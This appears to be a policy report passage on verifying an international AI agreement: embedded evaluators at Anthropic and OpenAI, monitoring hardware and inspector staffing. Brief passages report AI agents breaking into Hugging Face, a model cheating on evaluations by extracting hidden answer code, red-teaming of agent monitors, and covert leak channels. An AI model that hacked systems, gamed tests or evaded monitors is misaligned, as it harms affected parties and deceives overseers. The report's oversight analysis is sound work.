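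The researchers expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence and because members could keep buying chips. The two powers would need those countries to take part. If the United States and China halted development without binding everyone else, the MIRI researchers estimate that the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and securing supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The United States already relies on such countries to control the chip trade.

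## The case for independent evaluators and national institutes

Delegated inspection would give the work to people who already test frontier models, either at private evaluators, many of which are non-profits, or at government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A treaty body would have to recruit such people first. A few of them can learn a lot in a short time. In March 2026 one employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

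METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, starting in mid-February 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR therefore held confidential information from four competitors at once. An evaluator serving several governments would have to hold confidential information from rival states, which have more to lose.

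Government institutes are starting to agree on methods. In July 2026 their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which gives guidance on automated testing of language models. If testers in two countries follow the same procedure, each can check the other's results. China was not among the network's founding members.

### Two American plans

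In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), an industry-funded private organisation that polices Wall Street under US government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model might have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day.

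In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for something stronger: a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a related criticism of voluntary schemes, pointing out that comparable international standards bodies worked because ignoring them brought real penalties.

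Either body could supply inspectors to an international agreement, but both would answer to Washington. Hassabis wanted his tests to cover frontier models from every country, but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to submit to them. Access to the American market would give it some leverage over companies that sell there, but it would have much less over a developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. The board would include people from industry, the US government and the open-source community, with no seats for other governments. Those governments might also be wary of an American body because in June the United States used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models worldwide.

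A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would require the very largest developers to retain an independent verifier, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Outside assessments are voluntary for now, but the companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### From testing models to working inside companies

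Evaluators used to do most of their testing through an online connection, shortly before a model's release. The companies also kept much of the control over the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay evaluators regardless of their findings, and some declined the money.

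METR worked under a confidentiality agreement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

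External tests also miss much of what an inspector would want to know. A company may use a powerful model internally for months, and the danger then depends on what the model can access and whether anyone is monitoring it. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that might deceive their developers, argues that testing only the finished model will not reliably reveal such deception. It wants outsiders to examine the training run too, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards used in training and the developer's response to warning signs.

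The companies offered that kind of access in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

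### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team, and a barrier separates the six from their colleagues at METR, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

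Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms came out of hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

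METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works on these terms and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

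Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The comparison is also weak because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

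A different METR study gives the best evidence so far of how redaction works in practice. Over about eleven weeks from mid-August, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work was separate from the embedded arrangement.

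METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that METR can publish a finding that embarrasses its host shortly before the host sells shares to the public. But according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

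### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four firms' access varies with the task and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

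Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two organisations hope to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This is a narrower task than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

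OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may speak freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

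An unapproved engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that managers had ignored a warning during training could not do so without OpenAI finding out. Even if an approved colleague told the same story, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited the findings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet,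 that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both sides' comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is a serious gap if embedded evaluators are to be a model for treaty inspectors, whose main job would be to check compliance.

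### What independence would require

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, dated 18 September 2026. It asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It says evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to go straight to the company's board. Companies should have only a limited time to redact a report, and should redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

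METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the forum's terms. The forum would exempt only the data of customers and other third parties, whereas Anthropic also withholds model architecture, but that may not breach the terms if Anthropic's own risk assessors cannot see the architecture either. OpenAI's lists of approved staff are hard to reconcile with candid conversation. Its agreement with Transluce also bars the evaluator from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity two months before. Evaluators evidently accept weaker terms than they think necessary when the company decides whether to give them access.

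The forum's funding conditions are looser than one might expect. A company may pay its evaluators if the payment does not depend on their findings, but it should not own them or have other significant business with them. METR is stricter and says it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from their employees, although it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Goodfire is a more awkward case because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic pays Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

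The forum also wants protection against retaliation, but only for evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Korbak, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, an employee who reads about them may decide not to talk to an evaluator. A treaty could protect such employees, as the MIRI draft tries to do for whistleblowers.

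Three days after the forum's letter, researchers at GovAI, a governance think tank, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives priority to how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Transluce's six-week task and Apollo's four-month one were well short of continuous. A company that knew when the evaluators were leaving could also postpone whatever it did not want them to see.

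### Working for several governments

Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own evaluators, and either could presumably choose different ones next year. Under an international agreement, governments would have to make that choice instead. They might keep a joint list of approved evaluators, assign them to companies, and let a company object to an individual only on stated grounds, such as a financial interest in a competitor. Each country would also need a law requiring its developers to let the evaluators in.

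Deciding who receives the findings would be harder. METR publishes its reports, so every government can read the same redacted text. Governments relying on those reports to enforce a treaty would want the redacted evidence too. In Anthropic's case, that evidence might show a competitor how to speed up its own research. If METR gave the full report to both Washington and Beijing, it could strengthen the developers the agreement was meant to restrain. If only Washington received it, Beijing would have to trust an American non-profit's account of what it contained.

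An evaluator could avoid this by telling all governments only whether a company had crossed an agreed line. That would require an agreed way to measure, which does not yet exist. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Under a treaty limit of 100 hours, the same test data could have supported a verdict of either compliance or violation.

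In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She explains that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She still thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role. Her argument supports starting a treaty with rules that evaluators can check from records, such as whether a company reported an incident or ran a required test.

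Even a sound verdict might fail to persuade a rival state. China would notice that METR receives money from AISI, holds a contract with the European Union's AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency. CAISI is part of the US government, so a CAISI inspection of a Chinese laboratory would in practice be one treaty party inspecting another. Chinese evaluators would meet the same suspicion in the United States. The IAEA faced less of this suspicion when states delegated nuclear inspections to it, because it already had members from both Cold War blocs.

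Mixed teams might be the most promising arrangement. An American and a Chinese evaluator could run the same tests together in each country's laboratories, and governments that trusted neither could at least see whether the two agreed. An institute from a country on good terms with both, such as Singapore, could join them. But any team would see only the laboratories that let it in. An evaluator working at Anthropic would have no way of finding an undeclared data centre in another country, or even one that Anthropic had not disclosed.

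## The case for monitoring devices and few inspectors

Evaluators who work inside an AI company inevitably learn some of its secrets, which few governments would want a rival's inspectors to know. Some researchers would therefore leave most of the checking to devices. Equipment in a data centre would record evidence of what the chips ran, and computers that both sides had secured would compare that evidence with the company's declarations. People would mainly install the equipment, check it for tampering and follow up anything suspicious. The IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance equipment, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out.

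### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues sort possible verification methods into six layers, three of which rely on hardware. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state that fooled one would still have to fool the others.

| Layer | How it would work | People on site | Readiness in mid-2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they run | Inspectors check random chips for tampering | Some versions on sale, but attackers could probably defeat them |
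| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | Technicians install the taps and inspect a sample of them | No complete method for proving from the data that only declared work ran |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Technicians install the sensors and inspect a sample of them | Sensors could fit existing chips, but the methods for interpreting them are incomplete |
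| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Officials meet employees regularly, not necessarily at the data centre | Could start with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and look for inconsistencies | Interviewers, not necessarily at the data centre | Could start with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | None | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

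Security features built into chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but these features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's chips. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid that expense because technicians can add them to chips already in use, but they are imprecise. If power readings could misestimate the work of a 20,000-chip cluster by 10 percent, a company could hide the work of about 2,000 chips within the margin of error. Better precision might require a device on every chip, and therefore millions of devices. One device per rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

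### How a device could check the work without revealing the model

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme with two main parts. States would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres. They would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre where computers could examine sensitive data that no person from either side could read.

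The scheme depends on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. A company can therefore hand over a hash to commit itself to particular data without revealing the data.

Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent a week answering customers' questions with a model that had passed its safety tests. A device on the data centre's cables would hash the traffic going in and out, and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. The inspectorate would later pick some of the hashes at random, and the company would have to send the data behind them, along with the model, to the neutral data centre. Computers there would recalculate the hashes to confirm that the data was genuine, then run the model on the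 same questions to see whether it gave the same answers. If the company had secretly used another model, the answers should differ. The inspectors would learn only whether the records had passed.

Inspectors would not need to check many records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a company that had falsified one record in a thousand, whether there were a million records or a billion.

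The company might fear that the device on the cables was leaking secrets, and the inspectorate might fear that the company was using it to smuggle them. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the company a copy of every signal sent to the inspectorate. The gateway would also overwrite the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried as little information as possible. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the gateway needed, so that neither could choose the result.

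The model's own answers remain a large gap. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the inspectorate would have to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheat could use to encode information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The leak would shrink if the chips always gave exactly the same result, and in 2026 DeepSeek published software designed to achieve this for one of its leading models.

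The gateway also does not prevent forbidden computations. It only makes their results hard to get out of the building, which would hinder a company trying to steal or deploy a new model but matter less to an intelligence agency that needed only a short answer.

### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but thought it would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. Adding new security features to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then produce enough of them to matter. Simpler devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. But they also say that the cost and difficulty of putting such devices on networks at scale are largely unknown, so the estimate of several months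 is best read as the time needed for a first device. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years.

Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they warn that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers. The two papers agree on much, but they are not quite independent, since Miles Brundage co-authored both.

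Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had reached a similar view of the technology in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). They found that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research, but they were less discouraged because they thought physical access could often replace missing technology. For example, chips that can prove their own location do not yet exist in a sufficiently secure form, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. MIRI repeated the point in a March 2026 summary of the research, adding that inspections on this scale would require a tighter and more detailed agreement.

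Very simple hardware can also be useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the huge volume of data that thousands of chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the cabling, but would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

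Access is a weaker substitute for monitoring devices when inspectors need to know what a chip has computed. The inspectorate could rerun part of the work on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", or ask the company to show its code. If neither is possible, it could have the chips switched off, as under MIRI's draft treaty. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably have to choose between intrusive inspections and simpler rules, such as caps on the number of chips at a site.

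### What engineers have built since

There has been some progress since then, but only on a small scale. Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They point to existing network equipment that processes traffic at that speed, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They acknowledge that specialists would still have to test the device's security by attacking it.

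Two companies are working with real chips. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026. The post also describes a test site that a start-up, Lucid Computing, runs on racks of H100 servers. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the site is inside a government-funded research institute. The institute's own experts try to defeat the equipment, following a test plan that they write and Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid has agreed to publish the results, including failures. This is a better arrangement than a company testing its own product, but Amodo's post reports no results from either project.

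Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* also offers outside researchers a one-cabinet test site in Sunnyvale, California, though the company does not guarantee that it will contain AI chips. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, so a successful test on one cabinet would leave many questions about cost, breakdowns and installation at that scale.

The slow progress may partly reflect a lack of money. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices attached to AI chips, one leading approach. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Larger-scale government funding would be a fairer test of the estimate that useful devices are only months away.

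### The people who would remain

Even a mature system would need people to install the taps, sensors and cameras, and to confirm that no cable left the building without passing through the gateway. They might also visit during construction, much as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms and pipes. They would have to return whenever a company expanded its cluster or replaced its chips.

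Other staff would return at random times to check seals and cameras and open a sample of the enclosures. They would need enough technical training to recognise a substituted part, but would not have to understand the model. Officials from the host country could accompany them throughout, as they do in nuclear inspections.

Analysts would choose which records to challenge, run the neutral data centre and decide whether discrepancies mattered. At the failure rate that Meta recorded when it trained its Llama 3 models, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day. A company could disguise a few forbidden signals as failures, so analysts would have to distinguish ordinary breakdowns from cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that analysts who cannot explain an anomaly from the records ask the company for clarification, then investigate further or demand more intrusive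 checks. Inspectors would have to be available for those checks, however good the devices were.

Hardware security engineers would have the hardest jobs, examining the devices for hidden functions and continually trying to break them. Baker and colleagues want all parties to use the same designs, as simple as possible and open to public scrutiny. Each side could watch the devices being made, scan them on delivery and take a few apart. Inspecting a finished chip completely requires stripping it layer by layer under a microscope, which destroys it, so engineers can inspect only a sample this way. A 2026 survey from the Oxford Martin initiative, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary.

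Avoiding chips that both sides must trust can reduce the problem. In the gateway design, each side would supply the parts its own security depends on and watch the output of the other side's parts. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the same approach, with the security-critical parts kept small and separate from the powerful computers that rerun the work. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could also manufacture simple devices together in older chip factories, since these devices do not need the most advanced circuits.

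These arrangements suit the United States and China, which both have engineers who can examine a chip. Many other countries do not, and in a multilateral agreement they would have to rely on others' assurances that the devices were sound. If American and Chinese engineers both approved a device, third countries could be fairly confident that it did not secretly favour either one, but not that it would detect collusion between them. An international inspectorate could offer more assurance by employing its own hardware engineers and letting them pick devices at random from any site.

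Vouching for a device would also have to continue while it was in use. If every data centre used the same design, one newly discovered flaw could make the evidence from all of them unreliable. The inspectorate would then need inspectors at the sites until engineers had repaired or replaced the devices.

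## How many inspectors would be needed

The number of inspectors would depend on how many sites they watched, how often they visited and how long they stayed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many staff an AI inspectorate would need, but the older inspectorates allow a rough calculation.

### How the IAEA covers 1,300 sites

In 2022 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards had about 870 staff, of whom about 275 regularly carried out inspections, according to *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's bulletin. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, but the IAEA's own count is probably more accurate.

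The IAEA reported that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, or a little over two per site. It does this with short visits by small teams, usually of two to ten people. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which works out to under five person-days per activity.

The average inspector spends only about 50 days a year in the field. In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent 14,600 days there, including more than 2,100 in pandemic quarantine. Inspectors spend the rest of the year preparing, training and writing reports. A day in the field includes only four to six hours of work inside the plant, with up to 15 kilograms of equipment to carry. Before that work starts, the team may drive for hours, spend half an hour getting through security, agree the day's programme with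 the operator and read the accounts of nuclear material. In the evening they go through the results with the plant's staff and divide up the writing of the report.

For every inspector, the department has about two other employees. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), these employees plan how to inspect each country, analyse information, maintain instruments, run laboratories and look after the computer systems. The ratio doesn't include the people who work at outside laboratories. Inspectors collected more than 470 environmental samples in 2021, mostly dust wiped from surfaces, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of them.

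The IAEA's safeguards department had more than 900 people in 2018, when inspectors spent nearly 14,000 days in the field, according to its head, Aparo, in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*. The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities have risen since then, but the staff has hardly grown, mainly because member states have tried since the mid-1980s to limit budget growth to inflation. For 2026 they refused even an adjustment for inflation. A senior official quoted in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) complained that inspectors are expected to fly economy class for ten hours and then inspect a nuclear plant.

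The IAEA has coped partly by visiting some countries less. Where it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can check spent fuel at power plants once a year instead of every three months. It has also installed equipment that sends data straight to headquarters, and by 2022 it was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. The savings in fieldwork may be modest, since the agency estimated in 2010 that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days of inspection, roughly what five or six inspectors do in a year. That figure gives reason to doubt that devices could replace most AI inspectors, although the IAEA designed its equipment to support inspections, not replace them.

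A single country can also upset the staffing plan. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA created a separate office for that country, largely by moving people from elsewhere in the department, and did not permanently fill most of the jobs they left. In February 2026 it stopped all its field activities in Iran because of the war, and by June it had resumed only a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

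### Why the other inspectorates grew and shrank

The OPCW began inspecting in 1997 and had roughly 200 inspectors within a few years. It needed so many because governments were destroying their chemical weapons stockpiles, and inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were running. The inspectorate shrank as countries finished destroying their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, and the OPCW's remaining work consists of shorter visits to chemical factories, investigations, and staying ready for a challenge inspection.

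An AI inspectorate could not count on its workload falling as that of chemical weapons inspectors did. Those inspectors were overseeing the destruction of a finite stock, whereas companies keep building data centres. The work would shrink over time only if an agreement required states to shut chips down permanently or dismantle them.

UNSCOM kept a small permanent staff and assembled a team for each mission, mostly from experts lent by governments. The number of inspectors in Iraq therefore rose and fell with the missions, and the commission could use a missile engineer one month and a microbiologist the next without employing either. It had more trouble with analysis. From August 1991 the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, which took more photographs than the American analysts assigned to the work could examine. An AI inspectorate with thousands of sensors and too few analysts would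 have the same problem.

UNMOVIC had almost three years to recruit and train people before Iraq let it in. On 14 February 2003 its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that more than 250 staff were in Iraq, including about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors, 15 IAEA inspectors, 50 aircrew and 65 support staff. The inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites since late November.

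That is about four inspections for each UNMOVIC inspector in eleven weeks, while an IAEA inspector does about eleven activities in a year. UNMOVIC could go faster because its inspectors lived in Iraq, had their own helicopters and worked on nothing else, but few people would keep up that pace for years. After the inspectors withdrew, the commission kept a roster of more than 300 experts who could return, and continued to train them.

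### Calculating the number of visiting inspectors

For an inspectorate that relies on visits, the calculation is simple:

**inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector a year**

Suppose that an AI agreement covers 100 sites, and that inspectors visit each one six times a year, in teams of four, for five days including travel. Suppose also that each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field. Under these assumptions, the inspectorate would make 600 visits a year, which take 12,000 person-days, so it would need 120 inspectors.

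The IAEA's experience suggests that 100 field days per inspector is optimistic. At the agency's figure of about 50, the same programme would need 240 inspectors. But each visit in the example takes four people five days, or 20 person-days, which is more than four times the IAEA's average. With the IAEA's figures for both field days and person-days per visit, 56 inspectors would be enough.

AI visits may be longer. Inspectors would need several days to count chips, open a random sample of racks, trace cables and check the monitoring devices in a building with 100,000 chips, and they might also want to interview staff. An inspector who only had to confirm that a hundred seals were intact could finish in a day.

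The number of visits should depend on how quickly a state could do something forbidden. The IAEA applies this reasoning to nuclear material: it aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, but allows a year for natural uranium, which is much further from being usable in a bomb. Six evenly spaced visits a year would be two months apart, so a laboratory could start and finish the five-week training run in the Shanghai example between two of them. Inspectors would have to visit about eleven times a year to be sure of arriving during the run, which would raise the base case from 120 inspectors to 220.

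More frequent visits are unnecessary if a trustworthy device records what the chips do between visits. Inspectors could then review two months of records at once, much as the IAEA uses cameras and seals to cover the gaps between its visits. The strongest staffing argument for devices is therefore that they allow fewer visits to each site. Each visit might still need as many inspectors, because somebody would have to check the devices as well.

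### The cost in people of never leaving

An agreement that allowed no gap would need resident inspectors. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. After holidays, illness and training, a person who works 42 weeks of 40 hours supplies 1,680 hours, so each post needs about 5.2 people. Keeping two people on duty around the clock at each of 100 sites would take about 1,040 inspectors, nearly four times as many as the IAEA has worldwide.

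Even this estimate may be too low, because it gives each data centre only ten or eleven people, while Votkinsk had about thirty. If every site needed as many as Votkinsk, 100 sites would need 3,000 people, not counting those on leave between tours.

Much of that effort would go on staffing night shifts. If two inspectors worked weekday office hours at each site, and cameras and seals covered nights and weekends, 100 sites would need about 250 people, close to the number needed for visits at the IAEA's rate of field days. The inspectors would also get to know the building and its staff, and could respond at once if a device failed during the day. But they would have to live near remote data centres for months or years, and some would refuse.

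The table changes one thing at a time from the base case. The last two rows replace visits with resident inspectors.

| Arrangement | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| Base case: 100 sites, 6 visits, 4 people, 5 days, 100 field days | 120 |
| Average visit as short as the IAEA's (4.7 person-days) | 28 |
| Only 50 field days per inspector, about the IAEA's rate | 240 |
| 11 visits a year | 220 |
| 40 sites | 48 |
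| 1,000 sites | 1,200 |
| Two resident inspectors at 100 sites, office hours only | 250 |
| Two resident inspectors at 100 sites, around the clock | 1,040 |

Every term in the formula has the same proportional effect, so doubling the team size matters as much as doubling the number of sites. But some terms are much more uncertain than others. Team size might reasonably range from two to ten and field days from 50 to 100, while the number of sites could vary by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on what the agreement covers.

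### How many sites an agreement would cover

There is no international register of large AI data centres, and the number of clusters to inspect would depend on the size threshold states chose. Dividing the RAND paper's figure of four million Nvidia H100 chips by the threshold gives a rough upper limit. That limit would be 40 clusters at a threshold of 100,000 chips, 400 at 10,000, 4,000 at 1,000 and, in theory, 250,000 at MIRI's threshold of sixteen.

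The real number of H100 clusters above each threshold must be much smaller than these limits, since many chips sit in clusters far above the threshold and others in clusters below it. Counting other types of chip, including newer and faster ones, would raise the total. Still, the limits show how much the choice of threshold matters. With the visits in the base case, 40 sites would need 48 inspectors, whereas 4,000 would need 4,800, more than seventeen times as many as the IAEA has. Moving chips into declared facilities, as MIRI proposes, would give inspectors fewer sites to visit, but the owners, including some universities and small companies, would bear the cost.

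Inspectors could also cover many sites by random selection. Suppose the agreement covered 1,000 sites and inspectors visited 200 of them a year, chosen by lot, with the same team of four for five days. If each inspector spent 50 days a year in the field, 80 inspectors could do it. A company breaking the rules at one site would have a one-in-five chance of a visit that year and would not know in advance whether one was coming. That could be enough to deter a company that feared a large fine, but it would be much less likely to deter a government whose forbidden project needed only one year to succeed. An inspectorate could combine the two approaches, with frequent visits to the few dozen largest clusters and random selection for the rest.

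An agreement among a few states would not necessarily need fewer inspectors than a broader one. A bilateral deal between the United States and China would still cover most of the large clusters, so the number of sites might hardly fall. If each government insisted on sending its own complete team to the other's data centres, the two could not pool staff, and each would need enough inspectors for all of the other's sites. An international body's freedom to send any inspector to any site would depend on the rules about inspectors' nationality.

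### Testers, analysts and a reserve

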